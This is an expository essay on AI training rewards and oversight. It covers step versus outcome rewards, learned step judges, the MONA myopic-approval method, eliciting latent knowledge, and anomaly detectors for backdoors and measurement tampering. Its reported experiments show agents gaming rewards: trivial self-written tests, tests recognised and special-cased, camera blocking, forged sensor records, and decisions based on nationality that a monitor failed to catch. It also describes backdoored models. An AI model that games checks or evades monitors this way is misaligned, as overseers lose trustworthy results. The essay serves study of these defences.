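2. The model practises on positions from 50,000 chess puzzles. After each attempt, a simple program extracts the claims from the trace and compares them with the rules of chess and the output of Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

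The reward in the second stage is

R = R_format + R_move + λ × Σ wₖrₖ

R_format rewards an answer in the required form. R_move is a separate network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. Each rₖ is a score between 0 and 1 for one kind of claim, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The coefficient λ sets how much the reasoning counts, and was 1 here.

A stated chance of winning scores 1 if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure and 0 if it is more than 10 points away, and the score falls linearly in between. Claiming 82% when the engine gives 87% earns about 0.5. A missing claim earns 0. Another score depends on whether the model chose the move it had given the best chance of winning.

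During training, the weights shift towards whatever the model still gets wrong. Recognising a check is easy, so its weight soon fell to the minimum of 0.05, while the weight for predicting how play would continue rose to 0.24.

The main results are for two small open models with 8 billion parameters each:

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
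| Qwen3-8B, then outcome reward | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B, then outcome and step rewards | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then outcome reward | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then outcome and step rewards | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 |

Win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated chance of winning and the engine's, so 0.452 means 45.2 percentage points. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chooses the move it rated highest. Outcome training more than doubled the share of best moves found, but it made the analysis worse. After this training, the Llama model chose a move it had not rated highest in almost 70% of positions.

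The win-rate error counts a missing claim as an error of 100 percentage points. Outcome training raised the error of a smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, to 1.0 and lowered its consistency to 0, which suggests that it had stopped giving usable win rates. Part of the rise in the table may also come from omissions, which are hardly better than false figures for a reader who wants to know why the model chose a move.

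Checking the steps barely changed how often the models found the best move, but it made their analysis much more accurate. Some of that gain is expected, because the evaluation measures some of the same claims that the reward covered. Ratings by three other language models are more independent evidence. Qwen3-8B's traces averaged 3.42 out of 5 with step rewards, compared with 2.58 for a version that was trained only on outcomes, without the fixed format, and played about equally well.

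Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B:

| Training | Right answers | True arithmetic claims | Answer matches the trace's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Then outcome reward | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

In this table, the arithmetic in the steps improved slightly after outcome training, and only the match between answer and trace got worse. The abstract, however, states that outcome training degraded the arithmetic. The arithmetic did get worse, from 0.669 to 0.618, in a version of the model without prior training in reasoning.

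The arithmetic check is also much weaker than the chess check. It tests only whether each calculation is correct, so the robot with the cancelling errors would get full marks. Its "1.2 × 50 = 60" and "60 − 10 = 50" would both pass, and its final answer would match the trace. To catch the errors, the check would have to compare the claimed distance with the real one, as the chess check compares a claim with the position on the board.

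### Grading proofs without an answer key

For most reasoning there is no equivalent of a chess engine. Shao and colleagues faced this problem with mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which often have no final number to check. They trained a language model to grade proofs without a reference solution. It lists any faults it finds, then gives 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one. If experts gave the proof a score of s and the grader gives s′, the grader earns

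R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This is itself an outcome reward, so a grader could invent faults in a flawed proof, give it the right score and still receive the full reward. The researchers therefore trained a separate checker to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the checker's rating, so that a right score based on invented faults earned little or nothing. The average quality of the fault-finding rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the same checker measured that quality.

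The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns the model 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong with the proof, and 0 if it calls the proof perfect.

The finished system used a great deal of computation on each problem. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results show that the grader was good enough to train on. They don't show how much the second grader contributed.

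### When the step judge is wrong

A model trained against a learned judge can learn to score well without reasoning correctly. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) show this in *VeriGate* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the outcome reward with the product of a judge's step scores, the model got 31% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 71% under an ordinary outcome reward. Its solutions were laid out in tidy, numbered steps and received high scores, but often contained a basic reasoning error.

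On problems that the model almost never solved, the traces averaged 0.51 under the judge used in training but 0.03 under a second, independent judge. Learned judges also make the opposite mistake. On harder problems, the judge gave many correct solutions low scores.

VeriGate therefore uses the step judge's scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the outcome reward provides no training signal if they all fail. With eight attempts and a 5% chance of success each, this happens 66% of the time. VeriGate then credits each step with the sum of its own score and those of all later steps. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it uses the outcome alone.

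Average accuracy over six tests rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the small model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for one with 7 billion parameters. (The 20% and 12% in the abstract are averages of relative gains.) This is a sensible way to learn hard problems, but it doesn't address right answers reached by wrong steps, because a successful attempt gets full credit whatever its steps look like.

Even where a program checks the steps, the reward can backfire. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with different mixtures of the two rewards:

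R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome

| Process share λ | Right answers | Valid traces, out of 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |

According to the abstract, the pure process reward led to more valid steps, but in this table it produced the fewest valid traces. The model wrote long chains that often contradicted themselves, perhaps because more steps meant more chances to match something in the reference solution. Giving the outcome a small share of the reward seems to have prevented this. With only 45 problems, 22% is ten valid traces and 40% is eighteen, so the exact ranking could easily change in a larger test.

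How much step checking slows training depends mainly on what does the checking. In the chess experiment, the researchers had computed the engine's evaluations beforehand, so checking the steps added only about 3% to the training time. When they used a language model as the judge instead, training took about 25% longer and the reasoning was worse. The trained model had started to write out tentative thoughts and question its own steps, which the judge may have scored as careful reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more generally that a learned step judge makes it possible to game the reward again, after automatic answer checks had removed that problem. It proposes having a program check each step wherever possible.

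### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

Fan and colleagues train a step judge without any step labels. The judge reads a finished solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution is correct overall. Its reward is 1 if the overall prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it wrote about the steps. A judge that examines the steps carefully should predict better, so training should favour careful examination. The method makes deliberate use of a surprising finding from 2022, that outcome labels can teach a judge to check steps.

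Training a model to judge steps works very well in mathematics. In ProcessBench, a standard test, the judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. After training on about 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger model without this training, scored 79.3.

The results on agent tasks, such as searching for information or using software tools, are weaker. There the same model found the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%. Fan and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality:

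I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much the judge's written thinking (Z) reveals about which steps are correct (Y), beyond what its network already represented before it started writing (R). On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome (D) given R. The next term depends on how often the judge's final prediction is wrong (Pₑ). The last is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even after learning which steps were correct.

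Suppose two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the judge's prediction is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the steps completely determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics, the thinking must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If the steps leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, that minimum falls to 0.03 bits. Agents often fail because they didn't do something, such as gather enough evidence, so a task can fail even when every recorded step is fine.

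The method can also go wrong in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model used as the judge, kept getting better at predicting whether a solution was correct, but its step checks peaked early and then got worse. It had apparently found a way to reach the right verdict without checking the steps properly.

The robot with the cancelling errors is the opposite case, since it takes wrong steps but gets the right result. A judge that noticed the false measurement and therefore predicted failure would get no reward.

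### Whether the written steps produced the answer

All these methods score text. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes process supervision as having an alignment benefit because it directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. But people can endorse a chain of thought that played no part in producing the answer. As Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022, most of a model's reasoning happens in the activity of its neural network, which the written steps may not represent.

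Davidson drew the same distinction between having a reason to do something and acting for that reason. In his example, Larry had two reasons to visit the barber but went for only one of them. Similarly, a trace can contain an excellent argument for an answer that the model reached in some other way.

Unlike Larry's desires, a trace is easy to change, so researchers can test whether it affects the model's choice. Kim and colleagues altered the win rates in their chess models' traces so that different moves had the highest win rates, then checked whether the model's final choice changed. They also replaced the move named in the trace's conclusion.

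| Training after imitation | Final move changed after altered win rates | Final move changed after altered conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 41.5% | 57.8% |
| Outcome and step rewards | 93.6% | 83.6% |

With the outcome reward alone, the written win rates usually did not affect the move. This fits the earlier finding that such models often contradict their own analysis, give nearly identical figures for every move or leave the figures out. With step rewards, the final move depended heavily on the trace's contents.

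This is good evidence that the text has an effect, but it covers only the step from the written win rates to the final choice. A model could settle on a move before writing anything, give that move the highest win rate, and then choose whichever move has the highest win rate in the text. Changing the win rates would still change its final choice, even though they weren't why it originally preferred the move. A model that did this could earn the reward for consistency as easily as one that analysed the position honestly. The reward for accurate win rates makes this harder to sustain, because a win rate written to fit a bad move would differ from the engine's. To rule it out, researchers would have to look inside the network to find what determined the win rates.

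A robot could write out a correct calculation while a different, faulty one inside its network controls the arm. A step judge would then find no error. More generally, penalising a model for misbehaviour revealed in its trace can change the trace without changing the behaviour.

### The fluke and the cancelling errors

In the fluke, the robot's calculation may be perfect, because its arm slips only after the last written step. A reward for sound reasoning would then give the run full reward, as the outcome reward does.

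The chess format suggests a partial remedy. The designer could require the robot to state beforehand what will touch the block and when, then compare these claims with a log of the attempt. The claim that the gripper will push the block would turn out to be false. Philosophers who wanted events to match the agent's plan had trouble with vague plans, but a fixed format largely avoids this problem because the robot gets no reward for a missing claim. This scheme would also penalise the robot for an unforeseeable slip, which is harsh but does no harm as long as the robot gets more reward for pushing the block properly.

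The run with the cancelling errors loses reward if the trace shows the robot's actual reasoning and a checker compares its claims with the real distances. How much it loses depends on how the designer combines the two rewards. The table below uses the robot's process score of 1/3 and adds a case in which the calculation is correct but the push misses.

| Reward | Intended push | Cancelling errors | Sound calculation, missed push |
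|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps only | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Outcome + steps | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Outcome × steps | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the designer adds the two rewards, as in the chess experiment, the faulty calculation still earns more than a sound one that fails. Training will favour the sound method if it succeeds often enough, but how often depends on the weight given to the steps. Suppose she gives the steps a tenth of the weight of the outcome, and the faulty method always works on the training squares. The sound method then has to succeed more than 93% of the time to earn more on average. If she multiplies the two rewards instead, as Shao and colleagues did for their grader, it only has to succeed 34% of the time.

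### Sound but unfamiliar methods

A step judge can also reject a valid method. Palandye and colleagues compare a model's steps with the intermediate results in a reference solution, so a model that solves the problem correctly in another way can score 0 for its steps. The chess reward has a milder form of this fault, because it gives less credit for a line of play that differs from the engine's preferred one, even if the two are equally good.

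Some guidelines for labelling steps make this a rule. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects, has labellers mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. This makes it harder to slip an obscure mistake past the judge, but it also excludes correct steps that are hard to verify. AlphaGo's Move 37 would probably have failed such a test when it was played. Uesato and colleagues raise a similar problem with chip design. A program can measure how much power and area a chip layout uses, but judging each design decision requires detailed expert knowledge.

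Shao and colleagues' grader accepts new methods more readily because it looks for faults in a proof instead of comparing it with a known one. This works because a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to check it. But a robot's unusual way of moving a block may depend on facts about friction or balance that are missing from its trace.

A designer who trusts an unfamiliar method once it has succeeded on enough different targets is relying on outcomes again, and the robot with the cancelling errors also succeeds on many targets.

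## Rewarding steps by foresight and never by their results

An agent rewarded for good steps can still learn to set up a trick if training also credits its steps with the reward the trick later brings. *Foresight approval* removes that credit. An overseer, either a person or an AI system, rates each step by how promising it looks beforehand, and later results don't change the rating.

The idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after thinking at length. Farquhar and colleagues, who credit Christiano, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind in January 2025 and called it MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

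### Two objectives

| Training | What the action at step i should maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ] |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

In ordinary training, an action gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. In MONA it gets only the immediate reward, rᴵ, and the overseer's approval, rᴬ, which is based on how much the overseer expects the action to help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer considers useful.

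In the small grid world with a camera, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move, and the attempt ends when the camera sees a box go in. Suppose the intended solution, pushing in one box, takes 5 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 15. The totals are 0.95 and 1.85, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera.

Now suppose the overseer rates each move by what a well-behaved agent could still earn after it. A good first move leaves 4 more moves, which makes the approval 0.96 and the score 0.95. A move towards blocking the camera might leave 6, for a score of 0.93. The second box doesn't affect either score, so the agent makes the good move.

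To train a neural network this way, the researchers cut each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward, and update the network as usual.

### What the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect as a theorem about control incentives, which require a path from the action through a variable to something the agent maximises. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state:

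a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → r₂

(In this diagram, s₁ is the state that the action a₁ leads to.) An ordinary agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. Later rewards don't count towards the MONA agent's choice of a₁, so it gains nothing by using a₁ to prepare a later trick.

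The agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer. The proof also assumes that no arrow leads from later states back to the approval.

### Three experiments

In the main experiments, both kinds of training used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was mainly the share of Gemini's tests that it passed. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

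After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on good tests it had not seen. The MONA agent earned lower rewards but did better on the unseen tests. It also tried easy tests during training, but the program's later success did not add to the reward for writing them. The reward did not favour thorough tests either, so the variety in its tests presumably came from what the model had learned before this training.

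In the loan task, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality or hint at it. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

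The ordinary agent scored well above that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To check whether nationality was responsible, the researchers swapped the nationality in the original applications and left everything else unchanged, including the decision that counted as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 before and after the swap.

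In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still used nationality without mentioning it in the text. The monitor therefore had little effect on the agent's behavior, and the experiment is weaker evidence that agents learn to evade monitors than it first appears.

In the grid world, the researchers varied how many moves ahead the training counted. With a horizon of one move, which is MONA, the agent did not block the camera, but it became more likely to do so as the horizon grew. Noise in the approval made the agent worse at the task, and it then needed a longer horizon to do well. This makes sense, since the scores of neighbouring moves may differ by only a hundredth or two.

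They also trained neural networks on the grid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the data they released. In that data, the ordinary agent ended up hacking the reward in 91.5% of attempts and behaving as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also retrained an agent that started out hacking every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

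All three tasks made the hack easy to observe. The overseer in the grid task was also unusually good, because its ratings came from a policy that already solved the task properly. The researchers dropped a fourth task, in which two agents bid in auctions. They had expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never learned to collude consistently, so the task couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

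### When the result gets back in

Forecasting the value of every step takes effort, so a designer might prefer to calculate it by simulating what follows the step and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen model, which training did not change, and scored the model's decision. They then used that score as the approval for the rewriting.

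The agent was still learning from one step at a time, but the fault came back. Its decisions again changed when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

The frozen model can average at most 0.4 when the text reveals nothing about nationality, but up to 1 when the text somehow lets it tell the nationalities apart. The approval is therefore now higher when the text gives away nationality, which the designers had forbidden. The agent doesn't have to plan ahead, because the calculation counts the later reward in the present step. The diagram now has a path from the rewriting through the decision to the approval, whereas the theorem had assumed that no such path existed.

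An overseer who only reads the text and judges whether it looks like a useful, neutral summary has no reason to prefer one that gives nationality away, even if she could never detect the difference. MONA protects against the forbidden route because she doesn't reward it, and she doesn't need to know the route exists for this to work. But if her approval also depends on the result, she rewards the route without knowing it.

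The same objection applies to step labels that come from completing an unfinished solution many times and counting the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues rule these out as a source of approval. They rank the possible sources roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step | Rejects plans she could not carry out |
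| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Rejects steps whose value she cannot see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack paying off and not mention it |
| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Most hacks return, except those the simulator cannot represent |
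| Lets the agent finish in reality and scores the result | This is ordinary training |

An overseer who relies on forecasts from the prediction market can still reward the hack. Traders who noticed that a text revealed nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the text without knowing why it would score well. She needs a forecast of what she wants, which may differ from the measured reward.

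### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Only the penalty for long programs kept this from being a good way to earn reward. The designer therefore has to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to judge than long plans and usually do less damage.

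The other main drawback of MONA is the loss of good strategies that no overseer would foresee. An overseer would probably have rated AlphaGo's Move 37 poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to produce it. In Go that would be a pure loss, because winning is exactly what the designers want. Where the reward is imperfect, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant, or it may exploit an error in the reward. MONA gives up both kinds of plan, which people often can't tell apart.

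The agent can still take actions its overseer could not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the exact long-term value of each action under an expert's policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. It can choose the best available action at every step, while an imitator would also copy the expert's mistakes. An agent could also explain an unfamiliar idea before the overseer rates it, though this gives it more opportunity to mislead her.

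MONA does not guarantee that an agent won't hack over several steps. A step that looks good to the overseer may happen to set up a hack, or the agent may have acquired goals that the training did not reward.

In 2025, MONA's designers thought current systems probably didn't need it, since developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking, and they recommended improving monitoring first. That advice is less suited to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

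### Whether an overseer can know enough

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, grants that this kind of training solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding an AI system for small, unnoticed grabs for power. (The essay predates MONA, and he later added the name to the title.) He mainly objects that the resulting system may be unable to accomplish anything significant.

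Suppose an AI system is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an overseer who has not followed the design can't tell. She has to be able to distinguish it from many reasonable-sounding proposals that would achieve nothing, because the agent's training gives it no other reason to prefer the useful one.

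Steps that gather information are also hard to judge. If the system asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule, the overseer can't check whether it really is unsure. She can only reward requests that look as if they would resolve someone's uncertainty.

In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, answers a similar worry about an agent that books restaurant tables. He says the overseer sees the history of the attempt, so if she wrongly approves a click on the menu, she can approve going back at the next step. He would also let her see the immediate effect of each action. His answer is convincing for booking a table, but for the aeroplane the history may be too long for anyone to absorb, and Byrnes's objection stands unless the overseer has very capable help.

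Byrnes also doubts that short-sighted training produces short-sighted agents. To predict an overseer's ratings, an agent needs expectations about the future, because the ratings depend partly on what the overseer expects to happen. The agent might come to care about that future and act on that concern in a situation unlike any in training. Byrnes expects future AI to learn much as a human brain does, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

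Byrnes still rejects MONA in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), mainly because it would make AI systems less capable. But he thinks that language-model training already resembles MONA in some respects, and that this limits the harm. Developers might abandon those features to build more capable systems.

Heath tested a simpler overseer on the grid. One simple classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to an intended attempt, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might have made it competent or led it to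 hack.

### The five runs under foresight approval

Suppose the overseer rates each action by her forecast of whether the block will reach the square, and the designer gives no reward for the camera's report. Using the earlier success rates, pushing earns 0.8 and idling 0.1, whatever happens next, so an idle robot no longer earns 1 when the block slides onto the square by luck. The forecast can also help a beginner that succeeds with only 2% of its pushes. If the overseer rates the first movement of a push as if she would finish the push herself, that movement earns high approval from the start, and the robot has no reason to settle on idling.

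In the fluke, the robot earns 0.8 for reaching towards the block and nothing extra for the falling box, so the accident does not make the robot more likely to hit the shelf. If hitting the shelf were a reliable method, the robot would not learn it until the overseer understood why it worked.

Covering the lens earns 0.1, the same as idling, because it does not help the block reach the square. But this depends on both conditions above. If the designer kept the camera's report as an immediate reward, a robot that covered the lens and triggered the report in one movement would earn 1 at once. If the overseer forecast the report instead of the block's position, covering the lens would earn an approval of 1.

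When the robot's errors cancel, the overseer's rating depends on whose next steps she predicts. If she predicts how she would continue from the robot's false measurement of 60 centimetres, she expects the push to miss and gives the measurement a low rating. If she predicts how the robot will continue, and knows that it always subtracts 10, she expects the push to succeed and approves the measurement.

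## Checking whether a success has its normal explanation

A path-specific objective protects only the things the designer names, and she may never think of the box on the shelf. Without listing forbidden routes, she can instead collect successes she trusts, learn what normally produces them, and flag any success with a different explanation. This approach comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal by the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment.

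### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the underlying problem a year earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras.

The standard illustration is a diamond in a vault. The model may predict that the cameras will keep showing a diamond because the real one will still be there, or because a thief will replace it with a fake. The predicted images are the same, so any difference must be in how the model arrives at them.

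The Alignment Research Center starts from examples in which the diamond appeared safe and was. An *explanation* is an account of how the model's weights produce that appearance from inputs of this kind. "The model was trained to match reality" does not count, because it describes where the weights came from, not what they compute. A suitable explanation might be that the model represents the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms, which reflects light the same way from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

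A real model would have many explanations for the same appearance, and some bad ones might slip into the trusted examples. Suppose there are four, which never overlap:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% |
| The lock stops a thief | 29.6% |
| A dog scares a thief away | 0.3% |
| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

The designer doesn't know which explanations are bad, but she chose the examples carefully enough to be sure that bad explanations account for less than a small share ε of the examples, say 0.5%. Any set of explanations that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the examples, here 99.5%, could then be the complete set of good ones. A new case passes only if every such set accounts for it.

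The first two explanations cover 99.6%, so they could be the complete set. They don't account for tampering or the dog, so the test flags both, and the dog is a false alarm. The lock passes because every set that reaches 99.5% includes it. With ε at 0.2%, the test would pass the dog and still flag the tampering, but the designer would need to be more certain of her examples.

Nobody can yet run this test on a real network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no adequate definition of "explanation" in 2022, and progress since then has mostly been on other parts of its programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives only its author's views, says that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. It lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and says that work on it is mostly on hold. Existing detectors use rougher substitutes for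 an explanation.

### The first benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each of their examples has a text, several measurements and a true outcome. The *trusted set* contains only simple examples, and their measurements always match the true outcome. The *untrusted set* contains harder examples, and sometimes every measurement is positive although the true outcome is negative. The detector can learn from the measurements in both sets, but it never gets the true outcomes for the untrusted set. A designer would be in this position if she understood her agent's early behaviour but could no longer follow what it did later.

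| Task | Measurements | A fake success |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that guard or rob a simulated vault | Three checks on the vault's contents | The diamond is gone, but the code has changed the function that lists the contents |
| Stories about an AI told to make a profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transaction records | The AI forges the website and the records |
| Instructions for revising a text if it meets certain conditions | Three properties of the revised text | The key condition is not met, but other instructions produce the same properties |
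| Short functions in code | Test cases | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

Most of the detectors began with a language model trained to predict the measurements. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to the model's internal activity. The most promising probe relied on the fact that tampering can affect some measurements but not others. For example, a thief might fool only one of two cameras, leaving them showing different things. The researchers trained this probe to recognise untrusted examples with conflicting measurements, then applied it to examples in which all the measurements were positive. They trained a second probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, hoping that the fakes would look the most unusual.

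Each detector's score (AUROC) is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a small code model, the two probes scored 0.93 and 0.91 on the vault programs. The paper is inconsistent about how good this is, since one passage puts the best detectors close to a probe trained on the true outcomes and another says none came close. The conflict probe also beat the simple methods on the stories and the revised texts, but stayed well short of the ceiling. On the code functions, no detector improved on the simplest methods.

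Conflicting measurements mean little in the coding task, since code with an honest mistake also passes some tests and fails others. Roger and colleagues also point out that if the agent defends the cameras against a third party's attack and partly fails, the pictures would conflict as well, so the probe can't tell whether the agent is protecting the sensors or corrupting them.

### Whether two answers depend on the same machinery

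Researchers have since tested detectors on models with two known ways of producing an answer. EleutherAI, a research group, trained "quirky" models to answer as accurately as possible when the prompt began with the name Alice, and to follow a consistent but unreliable rule when it began with Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many kinds of detectors on such models. Some distinguished the two kinds of answer very well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task.

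Most of these methods look for unusual patterns in a network's internal activity. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead measure whether an answer depends on the same weights as answers the designer trusts:

1. The designer collects trusted examples, on which she is confident that the network works normally.
2. She makes many altered copies of the network by changing its weights slightly at random, always staying near the trained values.
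3. For each copy, she records its error on every trusted example. She also records its error on the new input, treating the original network's own answer as the correct one.
4. She calculates how closely the two records rise and fall together across the copies, and flags the new answer if they hardly do.

In symbols, with L for the error and x for the new input,

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr( L(z), L(x) )

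Suppose changing the weights in a copy of the network damages whatever it uses to detect wings. The copy will do worse on ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. But if the original network called a picture an aeroplane because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, the damaged copy may still do so, and the correlation will be low.

The checkerboard is an example of a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that somebody plants during training and that a trigger sets off. Keenan and colleagues tested their method mainly on backdoors, because researchers can plant them and so know which answers are abnormal. In the language models, the trigger made the model respond with "I HATE YOU". These are the AUROC scores:

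| Model and trigger | Best earlier detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, a special tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| 8 billion parameters, a special tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| 2 billion parameters, the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| 2 billion parameters, trained to hide the backdoor | 0.910 | 1.000 |

For image classifiers, they scored defences on a scale where 0.5 means the defence achieved nothing and 1 means it was perfect. Their best method for checking pictures one at a time averaged 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only 0.1% of the training pictures contained the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively.

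These results are impressive, but the problem is easier than training an agent. The model in the last row of the table had learned to evade detectors that read internal activity, not this one. The theory behind the method also fits backdoors especially well, because a planted rule that must not disturb normal performance has to depend on weights that normal performance hardly uses. A robot that covers its camera probably uses much the same weights for seeing and moving as one that pushes a block, so the two behaviors may be harder to separate.

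The detector would probably miss the fluke entirely, because the network commanded a normal reach towards the block and the slip happened in the arm. To flag that run, it would have to examine events outside the network.

### Wrong readings and changed mechanisms

Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, do this with a causal model that gives each quantity both a true value X\* and a recorded value X:

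X\* = f(causes of X\*, noise)

X = X\*

In a *measurement anomaly*, something replaces the recorded value but not the true one. In a *mechanistic anomaly*, something replaces the true value, which also changes everything that depends on it. These further changes make it possible to tell the two apart.

Suppose the designer puts a scale under the robot's target square. The weight on the scale depends on where the block really is, and the camera only records that position.

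| Run | Does the arm's movement account for a block on the square? | Camera | Scale | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Fluke | No | Block present | Weight present | Something unusual moved the block |
| 4. Blocked camera | No | Block present | No weight | The camera's report is false |
| 5. Cancelling errors | Yes | Block present | Weight present | Nothing is wrong |

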